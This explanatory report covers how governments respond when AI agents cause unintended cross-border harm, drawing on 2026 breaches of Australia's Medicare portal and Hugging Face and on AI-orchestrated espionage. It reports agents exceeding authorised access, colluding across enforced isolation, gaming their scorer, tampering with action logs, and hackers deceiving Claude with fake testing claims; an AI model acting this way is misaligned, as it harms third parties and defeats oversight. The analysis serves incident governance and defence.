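# How states respond when an AI system causes unintended harm across borders

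## What happens when an AI system harms someone in another country

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions by itself, such as using websites, running code or sending messages. A company can run an agent in its own country that has effects in another. If those effects are harmful, the two governments may have to deal with each other over an event that neither ordered.

Suppose a company in state A gives an agent a research task, and the agent breaks into the network of a hospital in state B while trying to complete it. The records system fails, and the hospital has to turn patients away. Nobody at the company has noticed. B can see only an intrusion with traffic coming from A.

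Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told the broadcaster VOA that Washington and Beijing would probably want to inform each other about certain incidents. He gave much the same example, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

### Who knows what in the first hours

Technicians at the hospital that was attacked know which machines have stopped, and they have logs with times and source addresses. Often they can also tell that software carried out the attack, not a person at a keyboard. Microsoft found this with ARTEX, an open-source attack framework in which an operator sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that ARTEX's rapid retries and jumps between attack stages stand out in logs. In one case, an agent went from searching for leaked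 credentials to taking data out of a cloud key store in five minutes. The source address is weaker evidence because people who use ARTEX can and do change it. The hospital can't determine from the speed or the address who started the software or why.

B is the affected state, where the victim is located, and its government starts with little more than the hospital's account. Canada was in this position in late November 2026. On November 25, its foreign ministry discovered that someone had breached an online system for export permits. According to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026), the government blamed "malicious cyber threats using AI-enabled tools" five days later, but did not identify the attackers or say whether they had taken anything.

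The developer, meaning the company or body that built the system and was usually running it, has the best evidence. The US law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether they can reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, outside contacts and approvals. A developer with all these records may still have no reason to look at them. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and the company did not discover the breach until August, according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of criteria for raising the alarm internationally to ten incidents. They identified a class of cases in which the developer sees the dangerous event but not the harm, which happens outside its own systems. A hospital where the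 harm occurs sees it but not the event that led to it.

A is the home state, meaning the state where the developer built or ran the system, or the state whose company runs it. These can be different states, for instance when a company headquartered in one country runs its agent on servers in another. In the first hours, the home state may well know the least about what happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the US or Chinese government could warn the other, each would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a rule, A's government may first learn of the hospital incident from B.

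### Three situations that look alike from outside

*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that an autonomous system could cause such an intrusion by malfunctioning, exceeding its instructions or being compromised, and that the affected country might struggle to tell whether the intrusion was accidental or ordered.

The hospital case, as told so far, is one of overreach, because a private developer's agent went beyond what its task allowed. The Australian breach is another example. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports the disclosure by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, and UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) adds that the agent exceeded its authorised access while performing a task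 in OpenAI's research. Overreach becomes loss of control when the operators cannot promptly stop or correct the system. Overreach can happen without loss of control, because a company may be able to halt its agent with one command but not know that it should.

In a state malfunction, the government of A or one of its bodies operates the system, so the government cannot say that a private company was the operator. The purpose may be harmless. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, and in one test an agent took actions in the real world. According to Lowenstein Sandler, AISI then worked with the code-hosting platform GitHub to remove what the agent had left there, suspend its account and notify the affected users.

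Military cases are more dangerous. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model in the spring of 2026 to produce an intelligence report that wrongly described a Chinese ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone caught the error, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an account of the same CNN report in the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times. People read the false report and prepared to act on it, so the AI was not acting on its own. If they had boarded the ship, China would have seen American forces seizing a Chinese vessel, but not the chatbot's part in it.

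When a third party misuses an AI system, the attacker is human but may not be from the home state. Nemeroff, in *The era of AI-orchestrated hacking has begun*, describes an espionage campaign in which Chinese hackers chose the targets and used Claude Code, a programming agent made by the US company Anthropic. The origin of another tool, ARTEX, is of little help in working out who is responsible for an attack, because Microsoft has seen Chinese and North Korean state groups use it, as well as criminals seeking money. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the engineer behind it denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and withdrew the code, but that copies and a commercial version remain in circulation.

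A third party can also hijack someone else's agent. One method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where the agent will read it and the agent treats the text as an instruction. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that sends a user's sensitive information to an outsider because of such an attack. If an attacker had done this to the company in A, the company's records would show its own agent breaking into the hospital during a task unrelated to hospitals.

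Whom B needs to deal with depends on the origin of the harm. If the system overreached, B needs the company's cooperation. If a state's system malfunctioned, B needs an explanation from A's government. If someone misused the system, B needs to find that person, who may be in neither country. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that security reporting assumes a malicious actor who exploits a weakness and an operator who suffers for it. That assumption pushes B towards searching for a malicious actor even in cases of overreach, where there is none.

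### What "we did not intend this" can mean

Unintended harm, in the sense used here, is harm that neither the developer nor the home state ordered or wanted, whether or not either was careless. A government that says "we did not intend this" may be making any of five claims, and they can come apart:

- nobody chose this target;
- the developer gave no such instruction;
- the government did not direct it;
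- the government did not know;
- the people responsible took reasonable care.

If the company's engineers in the hospital case had reported a gap between their test environment and the open internet, and their managers had left it open, the claim of reasonable care would be false. Everything A says about targets, instructions and its own role would still be true.

The case changes if criminals steal a customer's login and direct the company's agent at the hospital to extort money. Somebody then did choose the target, although A's government and the company can both deny having done so. In another version, A's intelligence service built and runs the agent and directs it at a telephone company in B, and from there the agent gets into the hospital on its own. A's diplomats could truthfully say that nobody chose the hospital, but they would be leaving out that their government ordered the break-in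 at the telephone company.

| Claim | Company ignored a known gap | Criminals took over an account | State operation spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody chose the hospital | True | False | True |
| The developer gave no such instruction | True | True | True of the hospital, false of the break-in |
| The government did not direct it | True | True | True of the hospital, false of the operation |
| The government did not know | True at first | True at first | False of the operation |
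| Those responsible took reasonable care | False | Depends on how the company guarded its accounts | Doubtful |

A government's claim that it did not know about the harm may be true at first and later become false. If the company telephones its government on Monday and the harmed country hears nothing until Friday, the government's claim of ignorance was honest on Sunday but false by Tuesday. The timing can also matter in law, because the duty of due diligence requires states to take reasonable steps against activity on their territory that they know, or in some versions should know, harms other states.

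Public statements tend to blur the five claims. When Albanese complained to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Altman replied that the agents "took actions we did not intend", according to Channel 4 News. His reply described what the company intended but not how careful it had been, and he could not speak for the US government. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline on which one government could tell another that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, The Straits Times reports. An unauthorised operation is not necessarily accidental, because a person may have deliberately chosen its target. In the first hours, "still under investigation" is probably the only one of these messages a home state can honestly send.

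"Nobody" here means no person. Whether the agent itself meant to do harm is a separate question and much harder to settle. After its own incident, AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed the setting was a fictional test. If the body that ran the test cannot establish this, a government would be unwise to base its assurance on an agent's state of mind.

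### The steps of a response

A full response has eight steps:

1. Detect: the victim or the developer notices that something is wrong.
2. Trace: technicians follow the act back to a system and its operator.
3. Assess intent: the affected state judges whether anyone ordered the act.
4. Notify: one government tells the other that an incident has happened or may be about to happen.
5. Assure: the home state gives the affected state reasons to believe that it did not order the harm.
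6. Contain: the developer stops the system and the victim closes the way in.
7. Investigate: both sides establish what happened and why.
8. Settle: they agree on who answers for the harm and who pays.

In practice the steps overlap, and states seldom finish the earlier ones before they start containing the harm. According to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), Canada took its export system offline, tested it and had it running again by November 28, before the government had told the public anything.

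Tracing is the technical part of attribution, which also has legal and political parts. Legal attribution settles whose conduct the act was in law, and political attribution is a government's decision to name somebody in public. The three can be settled years apart. B's technicians might identify the company's agent within a week, while lawyers go on arguing over whether A must answer for it and ministers decide to name nobody. Notification requires a way to reach the other government, such as an incident channel, which is a communication line that governments keep for urgent incidents, with named people at each end.

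This process begins only when somebody decides that the event counts as an incident. The definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm, such as injury to people, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident an "AI hazard", as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sets out. The event clearly counts as an incident if a hospital has to turn patients away. If the agent had only entered the system and left without disrupting anything, the event might count only as a hazard. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, would include the event either way, because its definition extends to a "near harm event". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several such definitions and observes that the choice affects what gets monitored,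 reported and investigated. B may therefore be treating as an incident something that A's rules do not require anyone to report.

### Why a company's accident becomes a matter between governments

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, both companies were American, so US courts and police could deal with the matter. (Hugging Face did use a Chinese model in its defence because it found the safeguards on a US company's model too restrictive, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).) If the company responsible were in country A and the victim in country B, the logs, the engineers and probably the servers would be in A. B's police could not compel anyone there to hand over evidence and would depend on A's authorities to obtain it.

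Private lawsuits do not fill the gap, at least not quickly, and the hospital needs to know today whether the agent is still inside its network. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but even this dispute over one man's reputation raised the questions of which country's courts would hear it and which country's law would apply.

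B's government also has to react before it knows what happened, and it will usually assume at first that it is under attack. Help Net Security reported that, in the weeks before Canada's announcement, the European Commission had confirmed an AI-driven campaign against its systems, and Italy and Switzerland had warned of autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure. A stray research agent found in a hospital that month would have looked like another such attack. Some of B's possible responses target A itself. One is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that an injured state may take to make a wrongdoing state comply with the law. If B takes a countermeasure over a private accident for which A is not legally responsible, B may itself be breaking the law. Automated defences could make matters worse. According to The Straits Times, Jiang fears that one country's defensive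 AI will respond on its own to suspicious activity and the other country will mistake the response for an attack.

Between allies, it may be enough for the harmed country's government to complain directly to the company. Albanese took his complaint about the health portal straight to Altman, and Australia had little reason to suspect that Washington was behind the breach. Between rivals, the governments need to deal with each other. Alpert, in *US v China*, writes of hostile actions "without a political decision behind them", and a rival government has no easy way to tell that there was no such decision. The company cannot vouch for what its government ordered or knew. Only that government can, but it would also deny an attack it had ordered. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Christopher LaRoche, who considered what would happen if AI agents got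 into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He found it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

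## The incidents of 2026 and what governments did

Between April and early October 2026, AI agents from several US developers left their test environments and got into other organisations' computer systems. In the best-documented case, the victim was a foreign government. Australian ministers later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, so outsiders can follow that case nearly day by day.

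### The Medicare portal, June to September

On June 18, US time, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then took both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, a website where researchers could look up aggregate statistics. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from the tabled documents, puts the access between 4 and 5 am on June 19 in eastern Australia. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent chose to "scale the fence"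 after the portal blocked its access to certain information.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. When Albanese announced it in September, he said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed it, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not written to the agency.

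OpenAI did not notice in June either. It began searching its old records only after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and the security team had documented the Medicare access by August 12, about 54 days after it happened. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives August 11, which may reflect US time.)

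OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Members of parliament asked Kwon why the company had not gone straight to ministers. He said staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

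OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on September 10. The company had sent it to an address the public uses to report security flaws. OpenAI's security team wrote that a model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The team had found no sign that the model had seen patient records or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

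The delay between access and notification was 83 days in either country's time. Press reports usually give it as 84 because they count from June 18, a US date, to September 10, an Australian one.

The email then moved slowly through the Australian government. The dates below come from Information Age's timeline, from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, and from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting:

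- September 11: the agency's cybersecurity staff find the email in a once-a-day check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- September 14: after a weekend, they begin testing whether the flaw exists, and their chief gives other technology executives a first warning.
- September 15: they confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency.
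- The same week: the agency tells its minister, Katy Gallagher.
- September 19: the news reaches the prime minister's office, along with the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- September 22: Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time.
- September 24: Albanese, who is in New York for the UN General Assembly, makes the breach public.

The agency's staff seem to have treated the message as a tip about a weakness, which was what the inbox was for. They spent their first working days checking that the weakness was real. But OpenAI had also told them that one of its models had already used it, and the people who would have to handle that as an international incident heard nothing for nine days. The agency took twelve days to accept the company's offer of evidence.

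Marles had met Altman at the beginning of September, about a week before the email and roughly three weeks after OpenAI's security team documented the breach. Marles said that Altman did not mention it. It is not public whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

No published account records a message from the US government to Australia about the breach. The documented route ran from OpenAI to a public inbox, then to the Australian Signals Directorate, and then to ministers. The two countries' intelligence agencies work closely together, though, and a message between them could have been left out of the tabled documents. It is also not public whether OpenAI had told any US agency about the breach before September 10, and if it had not, the US government had nothing to pass on.

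### What Canberra did next

Albanese set up a taskforce to urgently review how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents, and the Australian Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation. The taskforce was also to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. The agency took the portal, an old system, offline, and Gallagher asked for its data to go to the government's better-protected open data site.

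Marles said the breach's impact was "relatively minor", and Albanese repeated in November that its direct implications had been minor. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian account on bzh.life based on Reuters, reports that Maurice Chiodo of the University of Cambridge described the breach as a possible significant escalation compared with other agent incidents of the preceding months. These views are compatible, because the ministers were talking about the data and Chiodo was comparing the breach with other cases.

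The government's first account of the extent of the breach soon needed correcting. On September 24, Albanese named three other bodies whose websites OpenAI's models might have touched: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department of Victoria. Marles said that these contacts appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that by October 6, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, and that some of this data was non-public. The documents tabled in November added the failed attempt to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles had been relying on a few days of investigation, and nothing suggests that he was misleading anyone.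 Anyone who gives a foreign government an assurance that early risks having to correct it.

OpenAI apologised in a blog post, which SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) covered on September 29. A week later, Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney, which Altman had declined to attend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Kwon opened with another apology. It also reports his explanation that the company had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

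Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet contact, and would notify the affected party even before it fully understood what had happened. After another hack in the week before the hearing, he said, OpenAI had alerted the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. Little else about that incident is public. If Kwon's account is right, OpenAI can give warning within two days when it monitors its agents in real time, which suggests that the 83-day delay had more to do with how it had monitored and escalated such events than with any technical obstacle. The only evidence for the improvement so far is the company's own description of a single case.

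Finding old incidents is far more expensive. OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data, going back to November 2025, on around 7,000 dedicated processors. By the time of the hearing, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had acted in ways their users did not intend. It did not tell the committee which countries those organisations were in. Only the developer can run this search, so governments depend on it to find out whether they are among the victims.

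On October 27, the Australian Signals Directorate, which has to distinguish hostile intrusions from accidental ones, published its annual report on cyber threats. The report focused mostly on criminals and on hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea, but it also listed "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" as a new source of threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

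The government gave its full response on November 10, accepting all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to quickly report cyber incidents to the government. Officials will also consider a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by a model they developed.

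Accounts differ on how firm the reporting duty is. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, writes that Australia will require AI companies to report hacks. But Recommendation 3, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), only advises the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published text creates no new duty and sets no start date. Ministers' announcements went further than the review's recommendations. Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of the year, would set out how companies must notify the government, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. In early December, OpenAI would still have had no new obligation to report a repeat of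 the Medicare breach.

The government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Outsiders therefore can't judge how frankly the review dealt with the days lost between September 10 and 19. Services Australia, whose own handling of the email was at issue, was one of the agencies that ran the review. Documents tabled on November 23, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, provide some of the missing information. They also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

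No prosecution has followed, although the press was still reporting calls for legal action against OpenAI in October. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also states that the agent broke no current law. Marles had said in September that the incident "definitely does raise questions" on that point, and Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked him about it in November.

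On November 24, Foreign Minister Penny Wong presented an updated view of Australia's place in the world that included AI alongside the rivalry between the United States and China. UA.News counts the Medicare breach among the reasons for the change but does not quote Wong as saying so.

### Hugging Face, July

In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew about the attack before the developer did. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and coverage in the US magazine Fortune, both from August 2026, give these dates. Blesk's *AI agent napadl web vlády*, a Czech report based on Reuters, also says that the break-in came to light only about a week after it happened.

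Hugging Face and OpenAI both have their headquarters in the United States, so the case is more a test of tracing than of diplomacy. But the four days between July 16 and July 20 would have mattered a great deal if Hugging Face had been based abroad. It had publicly reported an attack, and OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had carried it out. If a home state had asked its developers during those days whether any of them was responsible, they could have honestly but wrongly answered no.

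Hugging Face used a Chinese model in its defence, and an investigator could also have mistaken traces of that model in the platform's records for the attackers' work. This would have cast suspicion on China in a case that involved two American companies.

OpenAI and two outside research groups published reports on the incident on August 26. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach. For Australia, the more important consequence was OpenAI's search of its old records, since the company might not have looked for the Medicare access without the attack on Hugging Face.

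### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Much less is public about the other developers' incidents. Anadolu reported that on July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, according to Reuters, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident. It is not established which countries the victims were in. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that the company had looked through "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no case like OpenAI's involving Australian government websites.

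Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, bzh.life reports. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, though the outlet calls Google's the first known case of an AI breaking out of a controlled test into real systems. The three companies' countries have not been established. Blesk reports, without further details, that Meta has also disclosed that its agents accessed outside systems.

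Part of the difficulty is that companies have decided for themselves whether to disclose incidents. Blesk writes that OpenAI disclosed some incidents late because it was slow to detect them, and others because it had at first decided not to publish them. A government trying to estimate how often foreign agents enter systems on its territory cannot distinguish these causes from outside. It may see few incidents because few have happened, or because nobody has told it about them.

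### A false report about a Chinese ship

The incident that came closest to a military confrontation began with a false intelligence report, written with a chatbot, that nearly led US forces to intercept a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, as CNN revealed.

This was a near miss in a state's own use of AI. The US government could have learned of it at once, without log files from a private company or a tip from abroad, because its own people had made the error and found it. It is not established whether Washington told Beijing. A government in that position has reason to stay quiet, since nothing had happened to the ship and an admission would have revealed the planned interception and how American analysts were using the tool.

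### The attacks of late November

The newest cases are harder to classify. On November 27, two days after Canada discovered the breach of its export permit system, someone attacked the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The department took some online services down as a precaution, but regular payments continued, according to Eastern Eye's *'We're at the tipping point'*.

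The following Monday, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools". Yeni Şafak's *Cyberattack on UK pensions system ‘enabled using AI,’ says Burnham* reports that his spokesperson had said on the day of the attack that the government had not ruled out malicious activity. Burnham has not said who was behind the attack or where they were. No public evidence shows that it was unintended or that it came from another country.

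Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of cyber defences across government. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *Early Edition* (2026) also reports him saying that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

He also called for an international agreement on AI safety, which he wants to pursue when the UK takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. One of its four proposed "guardrails" would have AI companies report incidents quickly. As in Australia, the developer would be responsible for reporting.

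### How long each warning took

Among the incidents whose origin is known, the fastest documented warning reached a government within two days and the slowest took 83 days. Delays in the table are counted from the harmful act.

| Incident | Delay to detection | Delay to telling the victim | Delay to telling a government | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, Australia (June) | About 54 days, by OpenAI; the agency did not detect it | 83 days | 83 days to the agency, 92 to the prime minister's office | Taskforce, parliamentary hearing, 18 recommendations accepted, regulator planned; full review not public |
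| OpenAI, New South Wales (around the end of September) | Within 48 hours | Not established | Within 48 hours | Not established |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face, United States (July) | At most 5 days, by the victim; 9 days, by OpenAI | Victim found out first | Not established | Probe by a US senator |
| Anthropic models, three organisations, countries not established (from April) | Not established; public by July 30 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
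| Google model, three companies, countries not established (May) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Meta agents, outside systems, countries not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| False US intelligence report on a Chinese ship (spring) | Before the interception, with aircraft in the air | Not established | US military knew at once; notice to China not established | Interception called off; any further response not established |

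## How an affected state can tell an accident from an attack

A government that finds a foreign AI agent in one of its hospitals has to establish where the agent came from and whether anyone meant it to be there. Early evidence comes mostly from the hospital's machines and mainly helps establish the agent's origin. Evidence of intent is more often in the developer's records or intelligence services' files, so the government gets it later, if at all.

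### What the victim can see

A well-equipped victim can evidently find out a lot on its own. Hugging Face published an account of its July break-in on July 16, five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. The company had recorded more than 17,000 actions, and its own AI agents used them to reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of the days it would usually take.

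Hugging Face could also tell that the intruder worked from many short-lived computing environments, kept moving its control channel between public services, and seemed to use a framework made for security research. But the company didn't know which model was driving the attack. It might have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With an open-weight model, there may be no developer that could look up who used it.

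Traffic records lead to a machine, which may belong to a cloud provider with thousands of customers. The accounts an intruder uses can also mislead investigators. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that third parties had left exposed on the internet. Anyone who traced those accounts could have been led to someone who had no part in the attack.

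Malware used to be a better clue, because analysts could recognise code that a particular group had written. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the Chinese hackers who used Claude Code for espionage relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools. Skill has also become a much weaker clue. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that investigators long took a sophisticated operation as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal". The company's investigators had seen a lone activist, scattered criminals and a state espionage operator each run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year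 earlier.

The intruder's behaviour is weak evidence of intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune reports that it sometimes simulated a command before running it and that most of its 17,600 actions failed. But spies also try to avoid damage, so restraint is consistent with either espionage or an accident.

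The material an intruder looks for is a stronger clue, if the victim can recognise it. The agents were looking for material connected with a cybersecurity test, but Hugging Face did not know on July 16 that such a test was under way. It reported the incident to the police. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as a step from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. That was correct about the agents, but a reader would have assumed that somebody had sent them.

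### What the developer can add

The developer may hold the name and payment details on an account, the instructions the agent received, a log of its actions and often the model's written reasoning. With these records, the developer can work out whether the agent belonged to the company or to a customer, and what somebody had asked it to do. Without them, an affected state that traces an intrusion to a company's servers learns only whose computers ran the model.

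In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude Code and named the group behind it GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Identifying the model would have led a victim to an American company, but the customers using it were Chinese. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored them.

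A human operator began each attack by entering a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator then reviewed its findings for two to ten minutes before approving the attack.

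Those approvals are about the best evidence of intent a developer can have, since somebody saw the target and the plan and told the agent to go ahead. The victim would have seen at most a short pause. However, a careless user who approves every request without reading it leaves much the same record of approvals.

The instructions given to an AI system are not conclusive evidence of whether an incident was an accident or an attack. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Someone who read only these instructions could have mistaken the operation for an authorised test. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, really were taking part in a security test when they attacked Hugging Face. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need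 to look at who held the account, what people approved and where the data went. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic found signs that the operators had passed their access to other teams for longer-term use, which would be hard to explain as an accident.

Account records can also point to the wrong party. In one set of breaches that Anthropic investigated, criminals stole a victim's API key, which lets software use a model through the victim's account, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Anthropic also alleges that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, silently forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, according to CyberScoop. An investigator who traced such requests to an account would find the intermediary rather than the customer.

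A developer's confidence in its attribution does not settle the question for others. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 describes the intrusions in detail but does not give the evidence linking them to the Chinese state. According to The Express Tribune, several analysts objected that the company had not released the technical traces other security firms would need to look for the same activity in their own data. Anthropic explained its reasoning more fully in 2026, when it tied another group, GTG-20006, to Russian espionage. One operator spoke Russian, the methods and targets fitted Russian state interests, and the findings agreed with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group. The group had targeted Ukrainian officials and stolen drone technology. This evidence is circumstantial, but outsiders can check some of it.

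Sometimes no developer has any records. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. A capable intelligence service has good reason to do this, so the state operations that developers catch may not be typical.

### Agents that choose their own targets

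According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the individual techniques in the Hugging Face attack were familiar, but the operator's speed and autonomy were new. The autonomy matters more for establishing intent, because investigators usually ask who would want access to the victim, which assumes that a person chose that victim.

No one at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how OpenAI's agents came to attack it. Two of the investigators work for METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the records. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange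 messages, and many of them had tasks that could not be solved as instructed. The agents looked for ways to trick the program that would score their work. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them. By the next afternoon, roughly 700 agents had joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked.

The choice of target thus depended partly on which credentials someone had left exposed. An analyst who asked who would profit from Hugging Face's internal data could plausibly have suspected rival companies and foreign governments that were all innocent.

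Attempts to hide an intrusion are also harder to interpret. At least 20 percent of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In every case the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than a person. Agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. A prosecutor would treat such statements from a human hacker as proof of guilt. Here they are evidence of how the agents behaved, but a foreign government cannot infer from them what OpenAI or Washington wanted.

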